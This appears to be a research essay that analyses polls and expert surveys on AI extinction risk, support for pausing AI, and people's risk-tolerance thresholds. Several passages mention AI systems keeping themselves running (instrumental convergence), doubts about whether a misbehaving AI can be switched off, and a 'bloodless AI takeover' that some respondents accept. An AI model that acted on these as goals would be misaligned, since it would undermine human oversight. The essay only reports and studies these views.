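If the people who see the risk and the people who want a pause overlap as little as possible, most people in each group are outside the other. If they overlap as much as possible, everyone who wants a pause also sees the risk. The published totals fit both cases equally well. The true overlap is probably larger than the middle column shows, since studies that follow individual respondents find that fear and support for restrictions go together, but the poll itself doesn't establish that.

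We can learn even less from it about gamblers like Ben, who see the danger and want to go ahead anyway. The 31% who favoured continuing could all have seen at least a moderate risk, or they could all belong to the 37% who did not report one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 40% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 would keep building more powerful AI. Since 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, there may be no overlap even between these two groups.

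Larger majorities leave less room for doubt. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 77% wanted to slow or stop and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least half of Americans must have given both answers. The poll also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 25% were unconcerned about human survival, yet at least 11% of Americans must be in both groups. They would accept slower AI for safety's sake without much fear of extinction. They may have other harms in mind: 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, against 33% who were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. (All these limits treat the percentages as exact, and sampling error could move them by several points.)

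Comparing political groups is a poor substitute for the missing table. Kamala Harris's voters were more likely than Trump's to see at least a moderate risk (70% against 60%) and to favour a pause (58% against 44%). This fits the idea that fear drives support for a pause, but the two groups differ in many other ways, including how much they trust a Republican government to handle AI.

The pattern also seems weaker when Independents are included. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 45% of Independents called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. But in a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 59% of Independents. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, and about a fifth of Independents seem to have had no view on pace, so fear of AI and the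 belief that it is advancing too quickly may be more closely related than these figures suggest.

### How the alternative changes the answer

Support for stopping AI also depends on the alternative. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between several pairs of policies. One policy was a ban on building AI more powerful than today's until further research had proved such systems safe. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that 63% preferred this ban to no regulation, while 17% preferred no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, which the survey called guardrails, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the guardrails.

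At least 29% of these voters must have preferred the ban to no regulation, and the guardrails to the ban. Their beliefs and values presumably didn't change between the two questions. Guardrails are a way to keep some of the benefits of AI while reducing the danger, and their appeal depends on how well a person expects them to work. A voter who chooses guardrails might tolerate a lot of risk, or might tolerate very little and trust the guardrails to remove most of it.

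In the same survey, 84% agreed with a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should address it. At least 63% of the sample must therefore have agreed with the statement but not chosen a ban over guardrails. These respondents appear to accept a serious danger, but they may expect guardrails to work, and some may have agreed with the part about Congress while doubting the part about the risk.

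### Fear of extinction and voters' priorities

One poll does report an overlap, though with a different question. The online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

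That leaves 2% who did both. If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect 27% of 6%, or 1.6%. In a sample of this size, that means about 60 people instead of 49, and rounding in the published percentages could account for the whole difference. About 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two issues, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have made little difference to whether people treated it as a leading political issue.

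We can't conclude from this that these voters "don't care", much less that they are willing to take the risk. A ranking of issues compares AI with other concerns, such as the cost of living, whereas a tolerance threshold compares the danger of AI with its benefits. Someone might support an immediate ban on advanced AI and still care more about prices and healthcare when choosing a candidate. They might expect disaster only in a distant century, or believe that no politician can prevent it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, mentioned the killer robots of the film *Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

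Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. An older poll suggests that a theoretical danger can be enough to win support for a policy. Elsey and Moss estimated in April 2023 that 72% of US adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life, and that 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research. At least 23% must therefore have supported a pause despite worrying little or not at all.

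### Studies that follow individual respondents

The same 2023 poll is an early study of how each person's fear of AI relates to their support for policy. Rethink Priorities ran it on 14 April 2023, a few weeks after an open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments, and used the answers of 2,444 people to estimate the views of US adults. The question mentioned technology leaders on both sides. An estimated 51% supported the pause, 25% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or didn't know.

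Elsey and Moss then used a regression to estimate the link between each attitude and support for the pause while holding the other attitudes constant. Support was higher among people who expected more harm from AI, worried about it more, or thought it more likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. People who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose the pause. Expectations of good or harm also predicted opinions on having a federal agency regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, but the links with worry and perceived extinction risk were not robust for that policy.

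Only 22% of adults thought extinction within 50 years was even moderately likely, so at least 29% backed a pause without holding that belief. Some may have thought that even a slight chance of extinction was too much, while others may have been worried about jobs or misinformation. Women favoured the pause more than men did, although they were more doubtful that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, which is a premise of many extinction scenarios.

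The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and animals, ran a survey covering a larger set of attitudes between May and July 2023. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed the answers of 1,099 US adults, who rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 7. The score for perceived risk averaged four ratings. One was for "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and the others were for statements that robots or AIs may be harmful to the respondent, to people in the USA and to future generations. The score for support for slowing AI averaged the ratings of three statements about public campaigns and government regulation. Support for a ban combined answers about banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres needed to train it, and the development of sentient AI.

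People who perceived more risk wanted stronger limits. The correlation, which would be 1 if the two scores moved in perfect step and 0 if they had no straight-line relation, was 0.60 for slowing AI and 0.64 for banning it. Bullock and colleagues then added explanations in stages. Demographics, politics and familiarity with AI accounted for 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust in government, AI companies and AI technology brought this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk brought it to 46%. In the final model, a person with about 1.6 points more perceived risk scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing and 1.0 points higher on support for a ban. (The points are calculated from the published coefficients and standard deviations.)

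The share of the variation attributed to perceived risk depends on when it is added to the model. Added last, it explains 18 to 26 percentage points. By itself, it would explain 36% of the variation in support for slowing and 41% for a ban, which are the squares of the two correlations. Its share is smaller when it is added last because people who distrust AI companies also tend to see more risk, so the earlier variables already account for some of the same variation. The industry-trust score also included a question about whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. People who answer no are expressing a belief about danger, but their answer counts as distrust in the model.

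### Why the unexplained part is not a measure of values

The full model leaves 54% of the variation unexplained. Some of this is random error, as in the example of Dev and Elif, whose reported beliefs matched while their real ones did not, so it can't all be attributed to differences in values. The published values of Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the statements that make up a score, make it possible to estimate how much is error. Alpha is 0.88 for perceived risk, 0.77 for slowing and 0.79 for banning, where 1 is perfect consistency.

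A standard correction divides the explained share by the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The share explained by perceived risk alone then rises from 36% to 53% for slowing AI and from 41% to 59% for a ban. Random error alone could therefore make the relationship look much weaker than it is. The correction is rough and doesn't account for mood changes that affect a whole questionnaire, but it shows that the unexplained share can shrink without any change in people's values.

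Other errors can make the relationship look too strong. A general dislike of AI can raise both scores. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would raise both scores because all four risk statements and all three ban statements are worded so that agreement counts toward a higher score. Bullock and colleagues checked for a common source of this kind and found that a single factor accounted for 37% of the variation across their main items, below the usual warning level of 50%. They describe the check as suggestive, not definitive.

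Even perfect measurement of these scores would not separate beliefs from values. Whether AI "may be harmful" depends on what a person counts as harm, so the part that perceived risk explains already includes some values. The unexplained part includes beliefs that the survey didn't measure, such as how much AI would improve medicine or whether a slowdown in one country would make any difference. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support both kinds of restriction, perhaps because they believed the government could make the restrictions work.

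### Objections that no benefit could outweigh

Most Americans seem willing to consider both the benefits and the risks of AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that majorities considered the benefits of expert-level and superhuman AI good reasons to develop it, and that majorities considered the risks good reasons not to. But a person can also object to AI whatever its benefits. In the threshold formula, such a person behaves as though p* were zero, however small they think the danger is.

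In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) came close to asking directly about willingness to accept the risk of AI. In their October 2025 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, they asked 2,519 US adults whether it is wrong to create AI "regardless of the potential benefits". About 26.5% agreed, including 7.1% who agreed strongly, while 49.5% disagreed and 24% neither agreed nor disagreed. On the opposite statement, that the potential benefits would make it irresponsible not to create AI, 35.6% agreed and 33.8% disagreed.

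The first result seems to overstate how many Americans would refuse AI on any terms. Taken literally, it puts them at about a quarter, but only 19.5% opposed research involving AI. At least 7% of respondents, or about a quarter of those who called creating AI wrong, therefore did not oppose research on it. Their answer may have expressed a general dislike of AI, or doubt that its potential benefits would arrive. The survey also described AI with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recognise faces in photographs, so people could object to creating it without having a catastrophe in mind.

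## What surveys of AI researchers show

AI researchers know the technology better than most of the public, and surveys often ask them for percentages instead of levels of concern. In October 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts ran the largest survey so far to ask them about both extinction and the speed of progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2022. Many gave extinction a sizeable probability, and respondents split almost evenly over whether faster or slower progress would be better. Nobody seems to have published how the two answers are related, so the survey doesn't yet show whether the researchers who favour faster progress think the risk is low or are willing to accept a high one.

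### Three questions about extinction

AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in how they described the cause or the period.

| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
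| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The 10% is odd because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, and a consistent person can't consider it a more likely cause than AI advances in general. Different people answered each question, but random assignment should have made the groups similar, and the 2022 survey produced the same medians of 5% and 10%. Perhaps naming a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. An analyst who compared these medians with a tolerance threshold of 7% would put the typical researcher below it on one wording and above it on another.

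Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that such a bias produced the 5% median. The invitation didn't mention risk, and the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

### The question about speed

AI Impacts also asked some of the researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel "most optimistic for humanity's future". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 675 answers:

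- 34.7% chose slower progress (4.8% much slower, 29.9% somewhat slower).
- 26.9% chose the current speed.
- 38.4% chose faster progress (22.8% somewhat faster, 15.6% much faster).

"Faster" led "slower" by 3.7 points, a gap that chance could easily produce in a sample of this size. Researchers in industry were also less likely to respond, so the true split may differ if they prefer a different pace. "Current speed" meant the speed of October 2023, so the answers don't show what researchers think of the pace in 2026.

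The question is partly about forecasting. Researchers have to predict how the future would turn out at each speed of AI progress and pick the speed with the best outlook, but they don't have to say how much risk they would accept in exchange for anything. Suppose a researcher, Greta, thinks humanity has a 95% chance of a good future if AI develops slowly and a 90% chance if it develops quickly. Her father has a disease that AI might soon cure, so in a vote she would choose fast progress and accept the extra five percentage points of risk. The survey would still count her as favouring slower progress, because she is more optimistic about it.

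Conversely, a researcher who thinks the danger is equally high however fast AI develops might pick "much faster" just to get the benefits sooner, and would seem willing to accept extra risk for them.

The question is easier to interpret than most polls in one respect, because researchers were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Nobody had to reject slower progress out of fear that a rival country or company would carry on.

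### The missing comparison

Grace and colleagues asked all respondents about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Of the respondents who were also asked about the speed of AI progress, 65.3% chose the current rate or a faster one. If the people who answered the speed question were typical, at least 23% of researchers saw a risk of 5% or more and still did not prefer a slower pace. The published totals give no such minimum for the 38.4% who wanted faster progress, all of whom could have put the risk below 5%.

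A cross-tabulation of extinction estimates and preferred speed of AI progress would show the actual overlap. Grace and colleagues compare extinction estimates by region, workplace and amount of prior thought, but not by preferred speed. Adamczewski (2024) used the survey data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* to study forecasts of when AI will reach various abilities. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon", but doesn't appear to have released them.

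Anyone could do the missing analysis, because AI Impacts has put the anonymised responses online. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post about Adamczewski's work, says the code for that work is also open for others to use. Nearly everyone who took the survey answered one of the three extinction questions, so almost all of the 675 people who chose a speed should have given a probability too. In a group that large, even a correlation of 0.1 would usually be detectable. The analysis would show whether the researchers who most expect extinction are the ones who want AI to slow down. It would not measure anyone's tolerance threshold, because the speed question is partly a forecast.

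### Likelihood, severity and benefits

The survey also asked 1,345 researchers how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario might concern people because it seems especially disastrous, especially likely, or both, and that their results cannot show which. Opinion polls about fear of AI have the same problem.

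A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came only seventh among the scenarios for extreme concern, behind deepfakes. Few researchers can think that deepfakes are worse than a catastrophe, so their concern probably depended largely on how likely or how close each scenario seemed.

On the long-run question, researchers divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Of the 68.3% who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48.4% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About a third of all the researchers therefore expected AI to turn out well on balance but also saw a substantial risk of disaster.

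These answers also reveal a gap in the simple threshold formula, which assumes that AI either causes a catastrophe or delivers its full benefits. The average researcher gave 23% to extremely good outcomes and 9% to extremely bad ones, leaving 68% for everything in between. Call the chance of the full benefits q, and suppose that the outcomes in between are about as good as having no advanced AI. A person then accepts when

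q × gain ≥ p × loss.

Two hypothetical researchers both put p at 5% and, like Ben, weigh the loss four times as heavily as the gain. If the gain counts as 1, the expected loss is 0.2 for both. The first researcher puts q at 50%, so the expected gain is 0.5, and accepts the risk. The second puts q at 10%, so the expected gain is 0.1, and refuses it. They differ only over how likely the benefits are, but an analyst who knew just their p and their views on speed would wrongly attribute the disagreement to risk tolerance.

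Researchers' views of the benefits can change while their views of the danger stay the same. In the journal version of the study, by Grace and colleagues, the median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. A higher estimated probability of catastrophe is therefore not the only possible explanation for their growing caution.

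Support for safety research is a poor measure of willingness to accept the risk, because people can support it without giving up much of what they want from AI. In 2023, at least 35% of surveyed researchers must have wanted safety research to have a higher priority while preferring that AI progress continue at its current speed or faster.

### When experts want AGI built

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They could choose never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. This is a more direct question about pace than the AI Impacts question, which was not about what people think should happen.

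Most AI safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, and Field found little consensus within or between the professional groups, which were very small. Field writes that 36 industry professionals preferred rapid development, but the 36 is probably a percentage, representing five people. Only 16.3% of the respondents worked in industry, which would be 18 people out of 111. The published percentages for the groups fit a total of 86 people better, with 14 in industry and 8 in safety research.

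Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from the AI safety fellowship that funded the study, so their answers may not be typical even of their own profession.

Field compared respondents' beliefs about the danger of AI with when they wanted AGI built, and found one of the strongest correlations in the survey. For example, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who would never build it averaged 1.8. Whether an off switch will work is a factual question, so at least some of the disagreement over timing seems to come from beliefs about the danger, unless enthusiasm for AI makes people judge it safer.

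People can be concerned about a risk without thinking it is likely. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. They may think the danger is smaller than people claim but still too large to ignore, as someone with a low p and an even lower p* would.

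### Familiarity with safety research

Experts who knew more about AI safety research tended to be more concerned. Field asked about ideas such as instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same subgoals, including keeping themselves running. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another idea was scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% thought that people can always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

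Field suggests that scepticism about the danger may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. If so, teaching sceptics about it would raise their p. But the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

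The AI Impacts survey shows a similar pattern with the same uncertainty about cause. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. (One table in the 2024 version of the study shows a much larger gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving extremely bad outcomes more than 10%. Another table puts the median for both groups at 5%, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%.)

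Field also ran a small experiment that could have separated cause from effect. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

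### AI safety leaders

People who lead work on AI risk give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers had invited people who work on these risks, many of whom presumably chose the work because they thought the danger was high, so the results don't show what AI researchers as a whole believe.

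The survey's only policy questions were about which problems deserved more money and effort. It did not ask how fast AI should develop, and one respondent used the comments to ask for a separate category for slowing or pausing AI.

Other comments show why a high p can be hard to interpret. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Someone with that view could report a high p and support AI without being a gambler, because they don't consider most of what they are predicting a catastrophe.

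### Where researchers and the public differ

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) compared AI researchers' views with the British public's in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They surveyed recently published AI researchers around the world in June and July 2024, and took the public's answers from a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics.

| Answer | AI researchers | UK public |
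|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

When the researchers and the public picked possible harms from a list, their top three were the same: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. Their views on the benefits differed widely.

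This suggests that the disagreement comes largely from the gain term in the threshold formula. Suppose a researcher and a member of the public see the same danger and dread it equally, but the member of the public expects half as much benefit. If the researcher's threshold is 20%, the other person's is about 11%. The public could therefore be warier of AI without thinking it more dangerous or being more averse to risk. In that case, reassuring people about safety would not address their main doubt, which is whether AI will benefit them.

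The comparison doesn't prove this, because picking the same harms from a list doesn't mean the two groups think those harms equally likely or equally bad, and the list mostly covered everyday problems, not extinction. But another survey, by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues discuss, also suggests that researchers expect more benefit than the public does. It found that 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

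The two large researcher surveys have also prompted an argument about methods. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters, which they say reveals little about how diverse and uncertain researchers' opinions are. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that its survey had a much better response rate, 15% against 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 responses they analysed are 4.3% of the 99,516 people invited. Both response rates are low enough that self-selection could substantially skew the results, and the risk is greater for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues.

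O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% gave an answer about existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use. The team presents this as a corrective to the attention extinction receives, but these figures don't contradict the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily worry more about misuse, which is already happening.

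About half of the researchers (51%) thought that AGI is inevitable, and they were much more likely than the rest to agree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk, or the problem of keeping AI in line with human values, as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable). The people who favoured speed were not necessarily the ones who named these worries, since about 95% of the group named something else. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable may also believe that delay would do little to improve safety, and could favour speed without being willing to accept much risk.

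A smaller survey that O'Donovan and colleagues cite came closer to asking about a trade-off. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, had 475 of its members choose between pursuing AGI directly and designing AI systems with an "acceptable risk-benefit profile", and 77% gave priority to the second. Members had to decide for themselves what "acceptable" meant, so two of them could have chosen that answer with one thinking of a 2% risk and the other of 20%.

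## Asking people for the highest risk they would accept

The most direct way to find out how much risk people consider acceptable is to ask them for a number. Asking each person for both p and p* would show that Ana and Ben agree for different reasons. Hardly anyone seems to have asked people both questions about AI. Psychologists began asking similar questions about other technologies in the 1970s.

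### Thirty technologies in 1978

The psychologists were responding to Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 tried to estimate from statistics how much risk society accepts. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that Starr assumed society had found a nearly ideal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity by trial and error, so the existing risks would be ones people accept. He concluded that acceptable risk grows with the cube of the benefit, so an activity that is twice as beneficial can be eight times as risky. He also concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from equally beneficial hazards they don't choose, such as food preservatives.

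But people may live with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, published in 1978 by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, asked people directly which risks they would accept. The 76 participants belonged to the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. They judged the benefits and present risks of 30 activities and technologies, and how far each risk would have to change to become acceptable.

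Participants thought most of the present risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption. Their ratings of present risk had little to do with benefit, but they would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. Familiarity, control and the potential for mass death also seem to affect how much risk people will accept for a given benefit. So people can distinguish the risk they see from the risk they would accept, and the level they would accept depends on benefits, as a tolerance threshold should.

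Their answers were relative ratings, though, rather than probabilities. *Rating the Risks*, a related study of the same 30 items, describes how participants gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others in proportion, so that 200 meant 20 times as risky. Suppose a League member rates handguns at 200 and says they would have to be four times safer to be acceptable. Her acceptable level is 50, or five times the risk of the least risky item, but we can't work out from that how many deaths she would accept. Because the researchers found the acceptable level by adjusting the perceived one, an exaggerated view of the danger would raise both.

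People also meant different things by "risk". In the related study, experts' ratings closely followed yearly deaths from each activity, but laypeople's ratings followed them only moderately. League members rated nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, and almost 40% of respondents expected it to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous. Their ratings seem to have reflected how bad an accident could be as well as how likely it was.

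Group averages also don't show whether people accept an activity because they think it is safe or despite thinking it is risky. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1983 study that sorted individuals by how they saw risks in relation to benefits. "Trade-off" respondents considered some activities both very risky and very beneficial, as Ben does with AI, while "polarized" respondents considered the beneficial activities safe. Finding one threshold for a whole society is harder still, and Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that researchers could identify one.

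### A small poll about AGI

Late in 2025, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, asked its readers for their P(doom) given that someone develops AGI, and for the lowest P(doom) that would make developing AGI unacceptable. The median answers were 15% and 1%. Someone who gave both answers would think the risk is 15 times their limit, and would weigh the loss about 99 times as heavily as the gain.

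These medians come from very few people. Twelve readers estimated the chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and each of the last three questions, including the one about the threshold, got five to seven answers. Two different respondents could have changed the 1% figure substantially. The readers had also chosen to take part in a poll about the end of the world, so they can't be treated as representative of the public or even of the forum.

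The poll is more useful for showing how people define doom. It asked for the mildest outcome they would count as doom, on a scale from mass suffering, through extinction and a bloodless AI takeover, to a future in which everyone gains but inequality grows. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom, so the author took the 15% for mass loss of life as the typical P(doom). People who do count disempowerment are likely to give a higher p, and may also give a higher p* because the doom they have in mind is, on average, less terrible.

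The author, for example, gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life and a 60% chance of disempowerment without one. The author counted both as doom, for a total of about 75%, and set the threshold at 80%. The author seems much more willing to gamble than Ben, but expected an AGI in control to help solve poverty and ageing, and feared that a pause before AGI could become permanent. By the threshold formula, an 80% threshold means that the loss is only a quarter as large as the gain, which would be an odd judgment about extinction but is reasonable if doom mostly means a comfortable life under AI rule.

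The author also wanted developers to pause once they reached AGI, before building anything more powerful. The author might therefore have seemed cautious in a poll about the pace of development, but would have seemed reckless in one that asked for the highest risk they would accept.

### The Faust parameter

The best-known name for a tolerance threshold is the "Faust parameter", which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined in a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?* Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI that year, used it to mean the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

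Aaronson's threshold, p*, does not show how likely he thought a catastrophe was. One of the first people to comment on the post understood this. The commenter did not dispute p*, but argued that nobody could reasonably put p, the probability of a catastrophe, below 30%, and that 30% was far too high by Aaronson's own threshold.

Other readers took the 2% as a forecast. In his next post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson pointed out that he had never said it was one, and then gave his first forecast. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from any cause, far above 2%. But he put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction at around 2%.

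That was in early March 2023. On 13 March, Scott Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed Aaronson's estimate of the risk of extinction as 2%, and Rethink Priorities repeated the figure in June. Aaronson did give this estimate, although the number had begun as a threshold, but the lists omit the narrow event it referred to. Anyone who quotes "Aaronson, 2%" also has to say whether they mean his estimate, p, or his threshold, p*, because he gave the same figure for both.

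Aaronson's support for continuing AI research "with extreme caution" is not evidence that he would accept the 2% risk he saw, because he also thought the AI race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity as in destroying it. If the two effects cancel out, AI adds nothing to the overall chance of extinction, and even someone with no tolerance for extra risk could agree to go ahead.

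The highest risk a person would accept also depends on the benefit. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the Faust parameter as the extinction risk at which Aaronson would halt AI development, given that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson's original bargain was for knowledge. A person might accept a 2% risk for one of these benefits and 0.1% or 10% for the other.

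Häggström also warns against applying the threshold to one AI model at a time. If each release carries a 2% risk, the chance of surviving them all falls below half at the 35th. To keep the total risk from 35 releases under 2%, the risk from each would have to stay below about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. Survey writers therefore have to specify whether the threshold covers a single model, a decade or the whole development of AI.

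Häggström declines to name his own Faust parameter. He says only that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. This range still shows that he considers the current risk unacceptable, because any threshold in it is lower than his p. When people refuse to give an exact threshold, researchers could ask for a range instead. They would need a precise answer only from people whose p falls inside their range.

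### Australians and airline safety

A much larger survey asked Australians what standard of safety they expect from AI. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of 933 people expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. A passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight is about 1 in 30 million, and these flights kill about 150 people a year. Noetel says expert forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher and AI experts put it 30,000 times higher.

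A rough calculation from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament comes close to both ratios. Superforecasters there gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Suppose that Noetel's lowest expert figure, a 2% chance of catastrophe, includes this and otherwise means the death of a tenth of humanity. With 8 billion people alive, the average toll is then about 580,000 deaths a year for 75 years, or some 3,900 times the toll from aviation. The AI experts' 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe give a ratio of about 28,000. (This is a reconstruction and may not be how Noetel did it.)

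The 4,000-fold gap is between the public's standard and the experts' probabilities, so it doesn't show that Australians themselves think AI is 4,000 times too dangerous. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 25% of Australians thought AI presented a risk of human extinction within twenty years. If both surveys describe the population accurately, at least 69% of Australians expect aviation-level safety but don't see such a risk. Many of them may think AI already meets their standard, at least for extinction risk, and might be happy for it to develop quickly.

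Researchers at the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the same kind of comparison in June 2026. UQ News (2026) reports that experts assessed 24 categories of AI risk and gave five of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes even if developers and governments took practical precautions over the next five years. Neil Thompson of MIT said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at that level as intolerable. Here too, the standard for acceptable risk came from other industries rather than from the AI experts who estimated the probabilities.

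The aviation answer also isn't a tolerance threshold, because respondents said how much safety they expected, which may be more than they would insist on if they had to give something up for it. Another question in the survey did present a trade, and half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives. The median threshold for this trade is therefore around 1%, the same as in the forum poll.

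It also means that at least 44% of respondents both expected AI to be as safe as flying and did not refuse a 1% risk when the benefits were large enough. A 1% risk is 300,000 times the risk of a flight. The comparison isn't exact, because the flight figure is for a single trip and the 1% is for the whole bargain, but no plausible number of flights would add up to a 1% risk. The two answers are probably consistent, since these people may want AI to be as safe as flying if possible and still be willing to accept some danger in exchange for a cure for climate change.

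In the same survey, 80% of Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this reduced the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. These people require a reduction of at most 0.45 percentage points for each year of delay. Most would even support a delay of 50 years. If the reduction in risk was the same, they require at most 0.09 points per year. A question about this kind of trade-off may be easier to answer than one about the highest acceptable risk because it offers two definite options. But respondents who thought the real risk was much lower than 5% may have valued the reduction less than the question intended.

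### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

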